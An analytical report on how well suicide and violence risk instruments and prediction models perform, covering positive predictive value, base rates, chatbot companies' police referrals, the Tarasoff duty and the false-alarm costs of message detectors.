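| Severity of thoughts, per point | 17 | 1.46 | 1.29 to 1.65 |
| Intensity of thoughts, per point | 10 | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.18 |

The figures per point look small, but they compound. A person with intent and a plan is four steps above a person with a wish to be dead, so if every step multiplied the odds by the same factor, the odds would be about 4.5 times as high. When the researchers analysed the five levels separately, a wish to be dead, non-specific thoughts and intent with a plan each predicted later attempts. The results for thoughts with a method and for some intent to act were too imprecise to tell whether they did too, probably because few studies had reported them.

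The figures for past behaviour are less reliable than they look. About 96% of the variation among the eight studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance, and removing an outlier lowered this only to 78%. The studies used different versions of the scale, different cut-offs and different follow-up periods. Both measures of past behaviour also showed signs of publication bias, so the true odds ratios may be lower. The figure for severity is smaller but more reliable, with more consistent results and no sign of publication bias.

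Only two of the studies examined deaths, the Stockholm one and an American one of 92,643 adults. Both found that past suicidal behaviour raised the odds of suicide, but two studies were too few to pool. The meta-analysis discloses that four of its authors receive royalties from commercial use of the scale. This is a reason to look for independent work, such as the Stockholm study, whose team had no connection with the scale's developers. The pooled results are modest, and the royalties don't justify dismissing them.

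Any clinician can also ask about past behaviour without a scale. Relying on past behaviour is a limitation for a chatbot, because a student who writes at two in the morning is unlikely to mention an attempt from three years ago, so the chatbot would have to ask.

### Why an odds ratio of 3 can go with a low PPV

The meta-analysis does not give a pooled sensitivity, specificity or PPV because its authors thought the studies' follow-up periods differed too much to combine these measures. That is a fair reason, but without these measures readers can easily take an odds ratio of 3 to mean that the scale identifies who will attempt suicide.

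Two hypothetical clinics each assess 1,000 patients and follow them for a year. In both, 200 patients report past suicidal behaviour and 800 do not. Attempts during follow-up are about ten times as common at the second clinic, which treats people who have recently harmed themselves.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts among the 200 with past behaviour | 8 | 73 |
| Attempts among the 800 without | 11 | 129 |
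| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| PPV | 4% | 37% |
| Sensitivity | 42% | 36% |

At the first clinic, the odds of a suicide attempt are 8 to 192 (0.042) among patients with past behaviour, whom the clinic flagged, and 11 to 789 (0.014) among the others, so the odds ratio is 3. But 192 of the 200 flagged patients did not attempt suicide, and 11 of the 19 attempts were by patients the clinic had not flagged. The second clinic has the same odds ratio, and its PPV is nine times as high only because attempts are more common there.

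An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, so one group can have three times the risk of the other and still have a low risk.

Real studies also find low PPVs, even with much higher odds ratios. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 statistical models and sets of clinical judgments, covering 20 million people. The pooled odds ratio for suicide was 7.7, more than twice the Columbia scale's figure for past behaviour and attempts. The PPV was 2.8% in the 36 cohort studies, which allow it to be calculated directly.

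### One week, one month and one year in Stockholm

The Stockholm study is the most useful single test of the Columbia screener, because it is large, measures deaths and includes very short follow-up periods. Bjureberg and colleagues studied all 18,684 patients who came to the city's only psychiatric emergency department over 20 months. Staff had about an hour and a half of training in the screener and asked its questions at intake, and the researchers then looked up deaths in the national register. The best cut-off was question 3, which asks about suicidal thoughts that include a method.

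| | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides among all patients | 13 | 30 | 107 |
| Sensitivity | 56.5% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Specificity | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Suicides among the 3,776 patients rated at or above the cut-off | 7 | 15 | 37 |
| PPV, from the row above | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

About a fifth of the patients had no complete rating. The researchers filled these gaps statistically to estimate sensitivity, specificity and AUC. The last two rows use only recorded ratings.

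As the follow-up period gets longer, the AUC falls and the PPV rises. The screener ranks patients better over the next few days than over a year, as would be expected of a screener that covers the past month. The PPV is low over short periods because so few people die in any one week. Bjureberg and colleagues calculated that even a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have had a one-week PPV of only 1.3%.

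The 2025 meta-analysis describes this study as the first to predict suicide over such a short period. This is right in the statistical sense, since patients at or above the cut-off had about four times the odds of dying by suicide within a week, although with 13 deaths the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 12.6. But the screener was poor at identifying which patients would die by suicide. Only seven of the 3,776 flagged patients did so that week, and six of the 13 patients who died by suicide were not flagged.

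Hospital admission makes the results harder to interpret but does not change them much. Among the flagged patients, three of those admitted and four of those sent home died by suicide within a week. Within a year, the totals were 24 and 13. Hospital may have protected people briefly, or staff may have admitted the patients who were most ill, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Bjureberg and colleagues conclude that the screener is a reasonable way to start a structured conversation about suicide. They would use its score only for decisions where false positives do little harm, such as whom to assess more fully or whom to offer a safety plan. They also say that clinicians should never use a low score to dismiss someone who voices concerns about suicide.

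### The same scale in other groups

Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018), in *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, tested the full Columbia scale on a group at much higher risk. They interviewed 804 adults at three Swedish hospitals who had recently harmed themselves, and used medical records to follow them for six months. In that time 165 people, about one in five, attempted suicide or died by it.

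The severity of suicidal thoughts barely distinguished these patients from one another, because 86% of them scored 4 or 5. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and earlier attempts, severity no longer clearly predicted the outcome. The intensity of the thoughts still did, but with an AUC of only 0.62. The scale has no official total score, so the researchers constructed one, which reached an AUC of 0.65.

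At one cut-off, this total score had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 54%, giving a PPV of about 28%. This was far higher than any PPV in Stockholm, but only seven or eight percentage points above the 20.5% that a clinician would have achieved by assuming that every patient would attempt suicide. Nearly all of these patients spent at least one night in a psychiatric ward after the first episode, which may have weakened the link between their scores and later attempts.

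Other direct tests of the scale had similar results. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which the scale's AUC for predicting later attempts was no higher than 0.67.

Kimbrel and colleagues' own 23-item checklist, the Durham Risk Score, did much better, with an AUC of 0.92 among 18,024 people whose data the researchers had not used to build it. Across everyone in the project, the 15% of people with the highest scores accounted for 82% of attempts. The top 1% accounted for 27%, and the paper's figures imply a PPV of about 22% in that group. This is the best result here for a checklist, and it is evidence against the view that suicide attempts cannot be predicted.

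About 96% of the people in the validation group came from the same national survey as most of the development group, so this was a weak test of whether the checklist works elsewhere. The survey also covered the general population, in which most people have never been suicidal. Such a mixed group is easier to rank than Lindh's patients, who had all recently harmed themselves. A threshold that flags only the top 1% would also miss 73% of attempts.

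### Machine learning on hospital records

Machine learning could in principle predict suicide and self-harm better than a questionnaire, because an algorithm can search thousands of details in a patient's records for combinations that no clinician would think to ask about. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of such algorithms. Together the studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

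In cohort studies, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, each with a specificity of 95%. They missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. At the base rates in these studies, the PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older scales, and not accurate enough to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

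Much of the earlier optimism came from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have already harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not, often in roughly equal numbers. Up to half of the sample may then have the outcome, which produces a very high PPV that no hospital could reproduce. The design can also inflate other measures. For self-harm, pooled sensitivity was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies.

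Spittal and colleagues also worked out how a typical algorithm would perform in different groups, using the positive likelihood ratio. This ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, or how many times more often a flag appears among people with the outcome than among people without it. The pooled values ran from 6.5 to 9.9, so a round figure of 10 slightly overstates performance. Multiplying the odds of the outcome before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag.

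For example, about 2% of people die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. A flag that multiplies the odds by 10 raises them from 2 to 98 to 20 to 98, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 17%. In the general population, where about 1 in 10,000 people die by suicide each year, the same tenfold increase in odds gives a PPV of 0.1%. For repeated self-harm, which happens to 16% of patients within a year of hospital treatment, it gives a PPV of 66%.

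That last figure is less useful to hospitals because it covers a year, and they mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is much lower. After discharge from a psychiatric ward, for instance, 6.5% of patients return to hospital for self-harm within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. The quality of the research is also a problem, since Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

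### Two reviews that seem to disagree

A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 167 statistical models and wrote that blanket criticism of the models' predictive performance is "not evidence-based". Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 on new groups of people, known as external validation, and five of those did well. One was OxMIS, which estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with severe mental illness. The other four, from a 2018 paper by Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or suicide death within 90 days of an outpatient visit.

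The two teams disagree mainly because they measured different things. Spittal's team measured how often a flag is right and how many cases the instruments miss. Seyedsalehi's team measured discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks people by risk (roughly what the AUC measures), and calibration, meaning whether its predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 2% risk and about 20 die, it is well calibrated, even though about 980 survive. On this view, a low PPV is not an error, because a 2% risk does not mean that a person will probably die.

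Both reviews include one of Simon's models. Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among their five successes, while Spittal's table gives it a sensitivity of 48% for suicide, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 0.3%. These results are compatible because the model ranks patients well, but suicide follows so few outpatient visits that nearly everyone it flags does not die by suicide within 90 days.

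The teams also chose their evidence differently. Spittal and colleagues averaged over machine-learning studies of very mixed quality, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues included simpler statistical models and picked out the best. Picking the best makes sense for a hospital that wants to adopt one model, but it gives little information about the field as a whole. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every model-development study and 27 of the 29 external validations as having a high risk of bias. The other two validations both tested OxMIS.

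Even the five successes have limits. In one validation, Simon's models for suicide overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among the patients with the very highest scores, whom a hospital would most want to act on. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* (Sariaslan, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2023), one of the two good tests of OxMIS, reported an AUC of 0.70. This is slightly below the Columbia screener's 0.72 at one week in Stockholm, but the groups and follow-up periods are too different for a fair comparison.

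Both teams also had earlier commitments. Fazel and Fanshawe, who wrote the favourable review with three others, helped to develop OxMIS. Carter, who co-wrote the unfavourable review, was first author of a guideline for Australia and New Zealand that advises against using risk levels to allocate care after self-harm. English guidance advises the same. Fazel's group replies that without a model, services allocate scarce care by clinicians' unaided judgment, which may be no more accurate.

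Spittal and colleagues are more persuasive about escalation, because someone deciding whether to send an alert needs to know how often the alert will be right, and a 0.3% risk is still low even when the estimate is well calibrated. Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more persuasive when a clinician wants an accurate percentage to weigh with everything else. But their review excluded rating scales and checklists, so a developer can't cite it to support the Columbia screener, which produces no percentage to calibrate.

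### What happens when a model moves

The newest study of this kind shows how easily calibration fails. OxSATS, a model from the same Oxford group, estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm from 11 routine facts about the patient. The development study, *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, reports a ranking score of 0.77 in Sweden, on the same scale as the AUC. At a cut-off of 1% predicted risk, the model had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71% over six months. About one patient in 100 died by suicide within a year, so the PPV at six months was probably no more than about 2%.

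In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) then applied the model to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. It ranked them by risk nearly as well as it had ranked the Swedish patients, with a score of 0.73. But only 106 died by suicide within a year, a little over half the number the model predicted. Suicide was less common in this group than in Sweden, and the hospital's records lacked one of the 11 facts and used different definitions for some of the others.

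After the researchers corrected the formula, its predictions matched the number of deaths almost exactly. This was inevitable because they had used those same deaths to make the correction, so a fair test would need another group of patients. They also point out that the old cut-offs no longer apply, so any clinic that adopts the corrected model must choose its own. A hospital can do this because it can eventually find out which of its patients died. A chatbot company usually can't find out what happened to its users, and without those outcomes it can't check whether a model's percentages are right for them.

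## Follow-up studies of violence risk instruments

Offenders and forensic patients commit violence far more often than psychiatric patients die by suicide, which is the main reason violence instruments have much higher PPVs than suicide instruments. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples from 13 countries, most of them from prisons or secure hospitals. Of the 24,847 people included, 5,879 offended over an average of about four years.

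The review covered nine instruments: four that predict violence (including the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide), three that predict sexual offending, and two that predict crime of any kind. The researchers counted people as flagged if the instrument put them at moderate or high risk.

| | Violent offending | Sexual offending | Any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
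| Base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| PPV | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| Number needed to detain | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Number safely discharged | 10 | 14 | 3 |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not go on to offend. The number needed to detain is how many flagged people the authorities would have to lock up for the whole follow-up period to prevent one offence, or roughly 1 divided by the PPV. That period averaged more than three years in the violence samples. The number safely discharged is how many unflagged people the authorities could release before one of them offends. The last two rows and the percentages other than sensitivity and specificity are medians across the samples.

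The violence instruments flag most of the people they assess. Suppose 320 of 1,000 offenders will be violent. An instrument with the sensitivity and specificity in the table flags 294 of them, along with 435 of the 680 who will not be violent. Its PPV is about 40%, eight percentage points higher than if a court flagged everyone. It is more accurate for the 271 people it clears, of whom about 26 will be violent.

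The violence instruments had a pooled odds ratio of 6.1. The suicide models that Corke and colleagues pooled had a higher odds ratio, 7.7, but a PPV of only 2.8%. The violence instruments therefore distinguish higher-risk people no better than the suicide models do. Their PPV is about 15 times as high because about a third of the people in a typical violence sample went on to be violent. If only 1% had, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 1.4%. The rate among a chatbot's users is presumably much closer to 1% than to a third. At a 1% rate, the high negative predictive value wouldn't mean much either, since a company could be right about 99% of its users by assuming that none of them is dangerous.

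Fazel and colleagues conclude that the instruments can roughly sort groups of people and help staff plan treatment, but that nobody should decide on detention or release based on the result alone. They still prefer instruments to unaided clinical judgment, which is less transparent and less consistent. They also found that actuarial instruments did no better than structured professional judgment. Whether probation officers improve on a formula when they override it is a separate question.

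The violence instruments' AUCs, from 0.66 to 0.74, are similar to those of the scores doctors use to predict heart disease. But a false positive on a violence instrument can keep someone in custody, while one on a heart score usually leads to advice or a prescription.

### After discharge and on the ward

Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, looked only at what forensic patients did after leaving hospital. They found 50 studies of 36 instruments, covering 10,460 people, and pooled the results of independent tests with more than 100 patients. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 for the Static-99, an instrument for sex offenders, to 0.72 for the ten historical items of the HCR-20 used alone. The full HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide both had AUCs of 0.69.

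The quality of this evidence is poor. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of weak statistical methods. Only nine studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, and only one checked calibration. Nearly all the studies relied on official records such as new convictions, so they counted an unreported assault as no violence. The HCR-20 figure is for the second version because there were too few suitable independent tests of the current third version to pool.

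Violence after discharge is also less common than in Fazel's samples. Ogonah and colleagues put the rate of reconviction for violence within two years at about 12%. At that base rate, the sensitivity and specificity from Fazel's review would give a positive predictive value of about 16%.

Surprisingly, the historical items alone did as well as the whole HCR-20. Their margin of error (0.65 to 0.79) overlaps with that of the full instrument (0.65 to 0.72), and only three studies tested them separately, so the clinical and risk management items may still be useful. Those items may also help staff choose a treatment even if they don't improve the ranking by risk. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants to adapt the HCR-20 for a chatbot, which can observe a user's present mood much more easily than it can learn about the user's past.

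Violence risk instruments seem to predict violence better over a day than over longer periods. Ramesh, Igoumenou and colleagues (2018), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence in forensic psychiatric hospitals*, separated instruments that predict violence within 24 hours from those that cover longer periods. They found support for using brief instruments to predict imminent violence, but accuracy beyond the first few days varied. Even the short-term instruments had mixed results on measures other than the AUC.

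This is probably because a ward is a good place to make short-term predictions. Nurses can see whether a patient is irritable or has started to threaten people, rate the patient again the next morning, and find out whether they were right. A chatbot has similar information in the user's words from the last few minutes, but it can't see the person or find out what happened next.

### Who ran the studies, and whom they covered

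Violence risk instruments perform better in studies run by their designers. A meta-analysis of 83 studies, covering 30,165 people, found an odds ratio of 6.2 in designers' own studies and 3.1 in independent ones. Researchers call this the authorship effect. Designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert witness work, and they gain professionally if their instrument succeeds. Designers or translators of an instrument co-wrote 25 of the studies, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

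The effect need not involve dishonesty. Designers may train their assessors more carefully and follow the manual more closely than a busy hospital does, so their higher figure could be real but hard for others to reproduce. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, since only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The designers of two instruments had earlier reanalysed studies of those instruments and found no such difference, but they did not report a statistical test. A chatbot company would be applying someone else's instrument in a new setting, so the independent figure is the better guide to its likely results, though probably still too optimistic.

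The evidence on whether the instruments work equally well across ethnic groups is mixed. Fazel and colleagues found no link between an instrument's accuracy and the share of white people in the sample. This is a weak test because it compares whole samples rather than the groups within them. A direct comparison of the groups, covering three instruments and 86,409 people, found almost the same correlation between scores and reoffending for Indigenous people (0.28) as for mostly white comparison groups (0.29). A broader analysis of 91 studies and 22 instruments found moderate accuracy for most instruments, but often with significant differences between the groups. The differences were clearest for measures that rely on fixed facts about a person's past.

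In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court found too little evidence that several well-known instruments, including the Static-99, were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The HCR-20 may also be less accurate in some countries than in others. *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China* cites a meta-analysis that found the HCR-20's accuracy in Chinese settings to be poor to moderate.

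Even if an instrument's scores correlate equally well with outcomes in two groups, it may not treat them equally. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents get more convictions for the same behaviour. Those convictions raise their scores on the historical items, and later convictions make the scores look correct. A study that measures violence through police records can't detect this problem, because the same bias affects both the prediction and the outcome.

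### What the HCR-20 needs to know

A first HCR-20 assessment usually takes 15 person-hours, according to the Chinese study. A trained assessor, often with colleagues from other professions, reads hospital and criminal records, interviews the person and compares the interview with the records. A chatbot has only the conversation, so the table sorts the 20 items by what information a conversation could provide about each.

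| | Historical items | Clinical items | Risk management items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages may show it | Violent attitudes | Violent thoughts or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability | Stress and coping |
| The chatbot learns it only if the user mentions it, and cannot check it | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; trauma | Response to treatment or supervision | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision |
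| An assessor needs records, an examination or someone else's account | Major mental disorder; personality disorder; response to treatment or supervision | Insight | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. A user might mention a diagnosis, and a long conversation might reveal something about the user's insight. But a chatbot can directly observe only about five of the items, and just one of those is historical. Even then, it sees only a small part of the six months that the clinical items cover. It also can't easily tell a threat from a line of dialogue for a novel, whereas an assessor can ask the person's family or check the record.

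A shorter instrument would save time but would not provide the missing information. *Agression and violent behaviour risk assessment* (Marinho and Almeida, 2021) describes FoVOx, a 12-item instrument that researchers built from the records of forensic patients in Sweden. It needs no long interview, but its items include previous violent crime and the patient's main diagnosis at discharge, which a hospital has on file and a chatbot does not. Fazel, who co-wrote all three of the reviews above, also helped to develop FoVOx, so those reviews' criticism of older instruments calls for as much caution as designers' praise of their own.

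### General risk and specific threats

The HCR-20 mainly assesses how likely a person is to be violent towards anyone over the coming months. When someone threatens a particular person, it is more urgent to find out whether they are preparing to carry out the threat. For example, one user might have three convictions for assault and want help with a job application, while another has no record but gives an ex-partner's name, the place where she parks and a date. Anyone assessing the threat would start with the second user, even though the first would score much higher on the HCR-20's historical items.

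The HCR-20's scenarios can cover specific victims, but researchers have barely studied the scenario step. The reviews by Fazel and Ogonah examined how well instruments rank people, not how often a written threat leads to an attack. The accuracy figures in this literature are therefore little help to a company deciding whether to call the police about a threat.

### When companies go to the police

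OpenAI has published more about these decisions than Anthropic has, and its rule has loosened since 2025. At first, its reviewers could refer a conversation to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported.

This rule came under the most pressure after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it without telling the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports eight deaths. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.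 Edelson is a law firm that represents Adam Raine's family against OpenAI, so it has an interest in how readers see the company.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, saying that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in the chat. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

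According to the letter, work on the criteria began "several months ago", so the shooting may not have caused the first change. The shooting did lead OpenAI to promise further changes and a direct contact for Canadian police. O'Leary's assurance about the banned account is weak evidence for the new rule, because a looser rule will always catch more of the cases that a stricter one missed. The number of harmless users referred also matters, but the letter doesn't give it.

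OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the process now works:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search for signs of violence in what users write and do.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
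3. Investigators look more deeply at a limited number of cases and assess the level of risk "using structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The third step sounds like structured professional judgment, but OpenAI doesn't publish the criteria, and neither this document nor O'Leary's letter names a clinical instrument. Target, means and timing are used to assess a specific threat. By no longer requiring all three, OpenAI has probably raised sensitivity and lowered specificity.

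A Florida case shows what the police can do with a user's messages to a chatbot. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* report, says that an officer saw signs of rehearsal and planning in the messages rather than vague venting. Deputies checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

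*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the second case, in which police in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

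In Florida, the woman's own evidence supported the referral, so the police did not have to rely on the chat alone. The Brazilian case is less clear. In both cases, investigators reportedly received only the user's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, and the farmer's lawyer has made this part of the defence. Without the replies, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot discouraged the user, encouraged him or played along with a story. An HCR-20 assessor would want to know that before rating someone's intent.

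OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every four million of the weekly users it had in October 2025. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals concerned a specific person or led to charges, so nobody outside the company can estimate the PPV. Even a count of arrests would not be enough to estimate it, because an arrest may prevent the violence the referral predicted. A needless police visit can also do harm. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing these numbers.

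The same announcement included two measures that depend less on judging who is dangerous. ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent, and it will be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. The first measure doesn't require predicting whether a user will be violent, although OpenAI must still work out who is a teenager.

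Anthropic also reports some users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In a second case, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts these as two referrals within six weeks and says Anthropic has published no threshold for either. The second case raises an extra difficulty because the company was assessing a threat against its own leader.

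### The duty to protect someone else

Therapists in California have had a legal duty to protect third parties since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or if professional standards should have led them to that conclusion.

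California later narrowed therapists' liability by statute. Liability now applies when a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

The American Stored Communications Act allows chatbot companies to disclose users' data in an emergency but does not require them to, as 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida stalking case, explains. The Act also sets no safety standard for these decisions. Courts could still extend something like the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. The main argument against this is that the duty grew out of a therapist's professional relationship with a patient, and a reviewer who reads a flagged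 chat has no such relationship with the user.

OpenAI's voluntary rule is broader than the Californian duty in that OpenAI may refer a user who has named nobody, whereas a therapist is liable only if there is an identifiable victim. It is narrower in that OpenAI promises to notify the police but not the person in danger. The Florida man had told ChatGPT that his ex-girlfriend did not know about the threats he was making there, and she might never have found out if the sheriff's office had not acted on the referral.

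Connecticut's law, which also covers imminent violence, only requires operators to refer the user to mental health resources. A referral may help someone who is frightened by their own thoughts, but it doesn't directly protect the person they are thinking of harming. The failure to protect such a person led to *Tarasoff*.

A duty to report could also make people less willing to talk. According to the Chinese article, users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, so those who need help go unnoticed. It compares this to the conflict between confidentiality and warning in *Tarasoff*. The concern is plausible, but the size of the effect could differ between therapy and chatbots. A patient can ask a therapist at the first session what would justify breaking confidentiality, while someone who tells a chatbot about a violent fantasy knows much less about what would lead to a report, particularly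 if the company has not published its threshold.

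## How many false alarms to expect, and what they cost

Whatever threshold a company sets for escalation, it will sometimes send help, or the police, to people who don't need it. The company can estimate how often this will happen from its detector's sensitivity and specificity and the base rate of whatever the detector is meant to detect.

### From accuracy to false alarms

Suppose a detector checks N people, and a share p of them have the outcome. It correctly flags N × p × sensitivity people. The other N × (1 − p) people do not have the outcome, and the detector wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out N and gives the PPV:

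PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For a rare outcome, this is close to p × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), or the base rate multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio. If an outcome is ten times rarer, the detector needs a likelihood ratio about ten times higher to reach the same PPV.

If a chatbot has one million users and 9 in 100,000 die by suicide each year, roughly the world rate, 90 of them will die this way within a year. A detector with 80% sensitivity flags 72 of them in advance and misses 18. In the last row of the table, the target is instead messages that express suicidal planning or intent, which OpenAI estimates 0.15% of users send in a given week.

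| Target | Specificity | Users with the outcome | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 99% | 90 | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Suicide within a year | 50% | 90 | 72 | 499,955 | 0.014% |
| Planning or intent expressed this week | 99% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% |

These inputs are illustrative, and those in the first row are optimistic. With the average accuracy Spittal and colleagues found for machine-learning algorithms, the PPV for suicide would be only 0.08%.

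Detecting a message instead of predicting a death makes the PPV about 15 times as high, even if the detector is no more accurate. The assumed accuracy is also more believable, because the evidence is in the message and clinicians can check whether the detector classified it correctly. Still, about nine in ten flags would be wrong, including flags on messages from novelists, people quoting song lyrics and people worried about a friend.

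As in Stockholm, the PPV is even lower over a shorter period. In an average week, fewer than two of the million users would die by suicide, so a detector with the accuracy in the first row would raise over 7,000 false alarms for each death it correctly predicted. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) modelled the same problem for patients who have just left a psychiatric ward. Using the accuracy that Large and colleagues found for older methods, they estimated 77 false positives per correct prediction over a year and about 4,600 over a single day.

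A message detector also runs continuously. If it wrongly flagged 1% of users each week, and its errors fell at random, about 41% of users would have at least one false alarm within a year. In practice the errors would fall repeatedly on the same users, so a crime writer might set it off every week while most users never would.

For half of its flags to be right, the detector of planning and intent would need a specificity of about 99.88%, or about one false alarm for every 830 users without the outcome. That may be achievable, but a developer could confirm it only by testing many thousands of ordinary conversations. A release test with forty variants of one worrying message can't measure an error rate that low.

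### What probability justifies which action

Whether an 11% PPV is good enough depends on what the company does next. Let p now be the probability that a particular user needs an action. If the user needs it, the action brings a benefit B, and if not, it does harm C. On average, acting brings p × B in benefit and (1 − p) × C in harm, so it is worth acting when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (B + C).

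The table applies this rule to four actions. The ratios are invented, and readers may want to substitute their own.

| Action | Harm if needless | Benefit as a multiple of that harm | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | A moment's awkwardness | 500 | 0.2% |
| Helpline number | Irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off | 100 | 1% |
| Alert to a contact | Lost privacy and a frightened relative | 9 | 10% |
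| Police visit | Fear, force or an unwanted hospital stay | 1 | 50% |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the student who wants to sleep "till it's over" is having suicidal thoughts. On these figures, the chatbot should ask about it and can offer a helpline number, but nobody should alert the student's sister. Using a single cut-off for every action would get some of these decisions badly wrong. If the cut-off were 50%, the chatbot would not ask a user who had a 40% chance of being suicidal. The company could send police to 500 people to reach one who needed them if it were 0.2%.

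"Needed" also means something different for each action. A gentle question is useful to anyone with suicidal thoughts, while a police visit is necessary only if someone is in immediate danger and nothing gentler will reach them. Far fewer users meet the second description, so if there is an 11% chance that a user has expressed a plan, the chance that the user needs the police is lower. As the action becomes more drastic, the probability required to justify it rises, while the probability that it is needed falls.

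The PPV is also an average across all flagged users. Users just above the detector's threshold are less likely to need help than those far above it, so an action can be worthwhile for the flagged group as a whole but wrong for users near the threshold.

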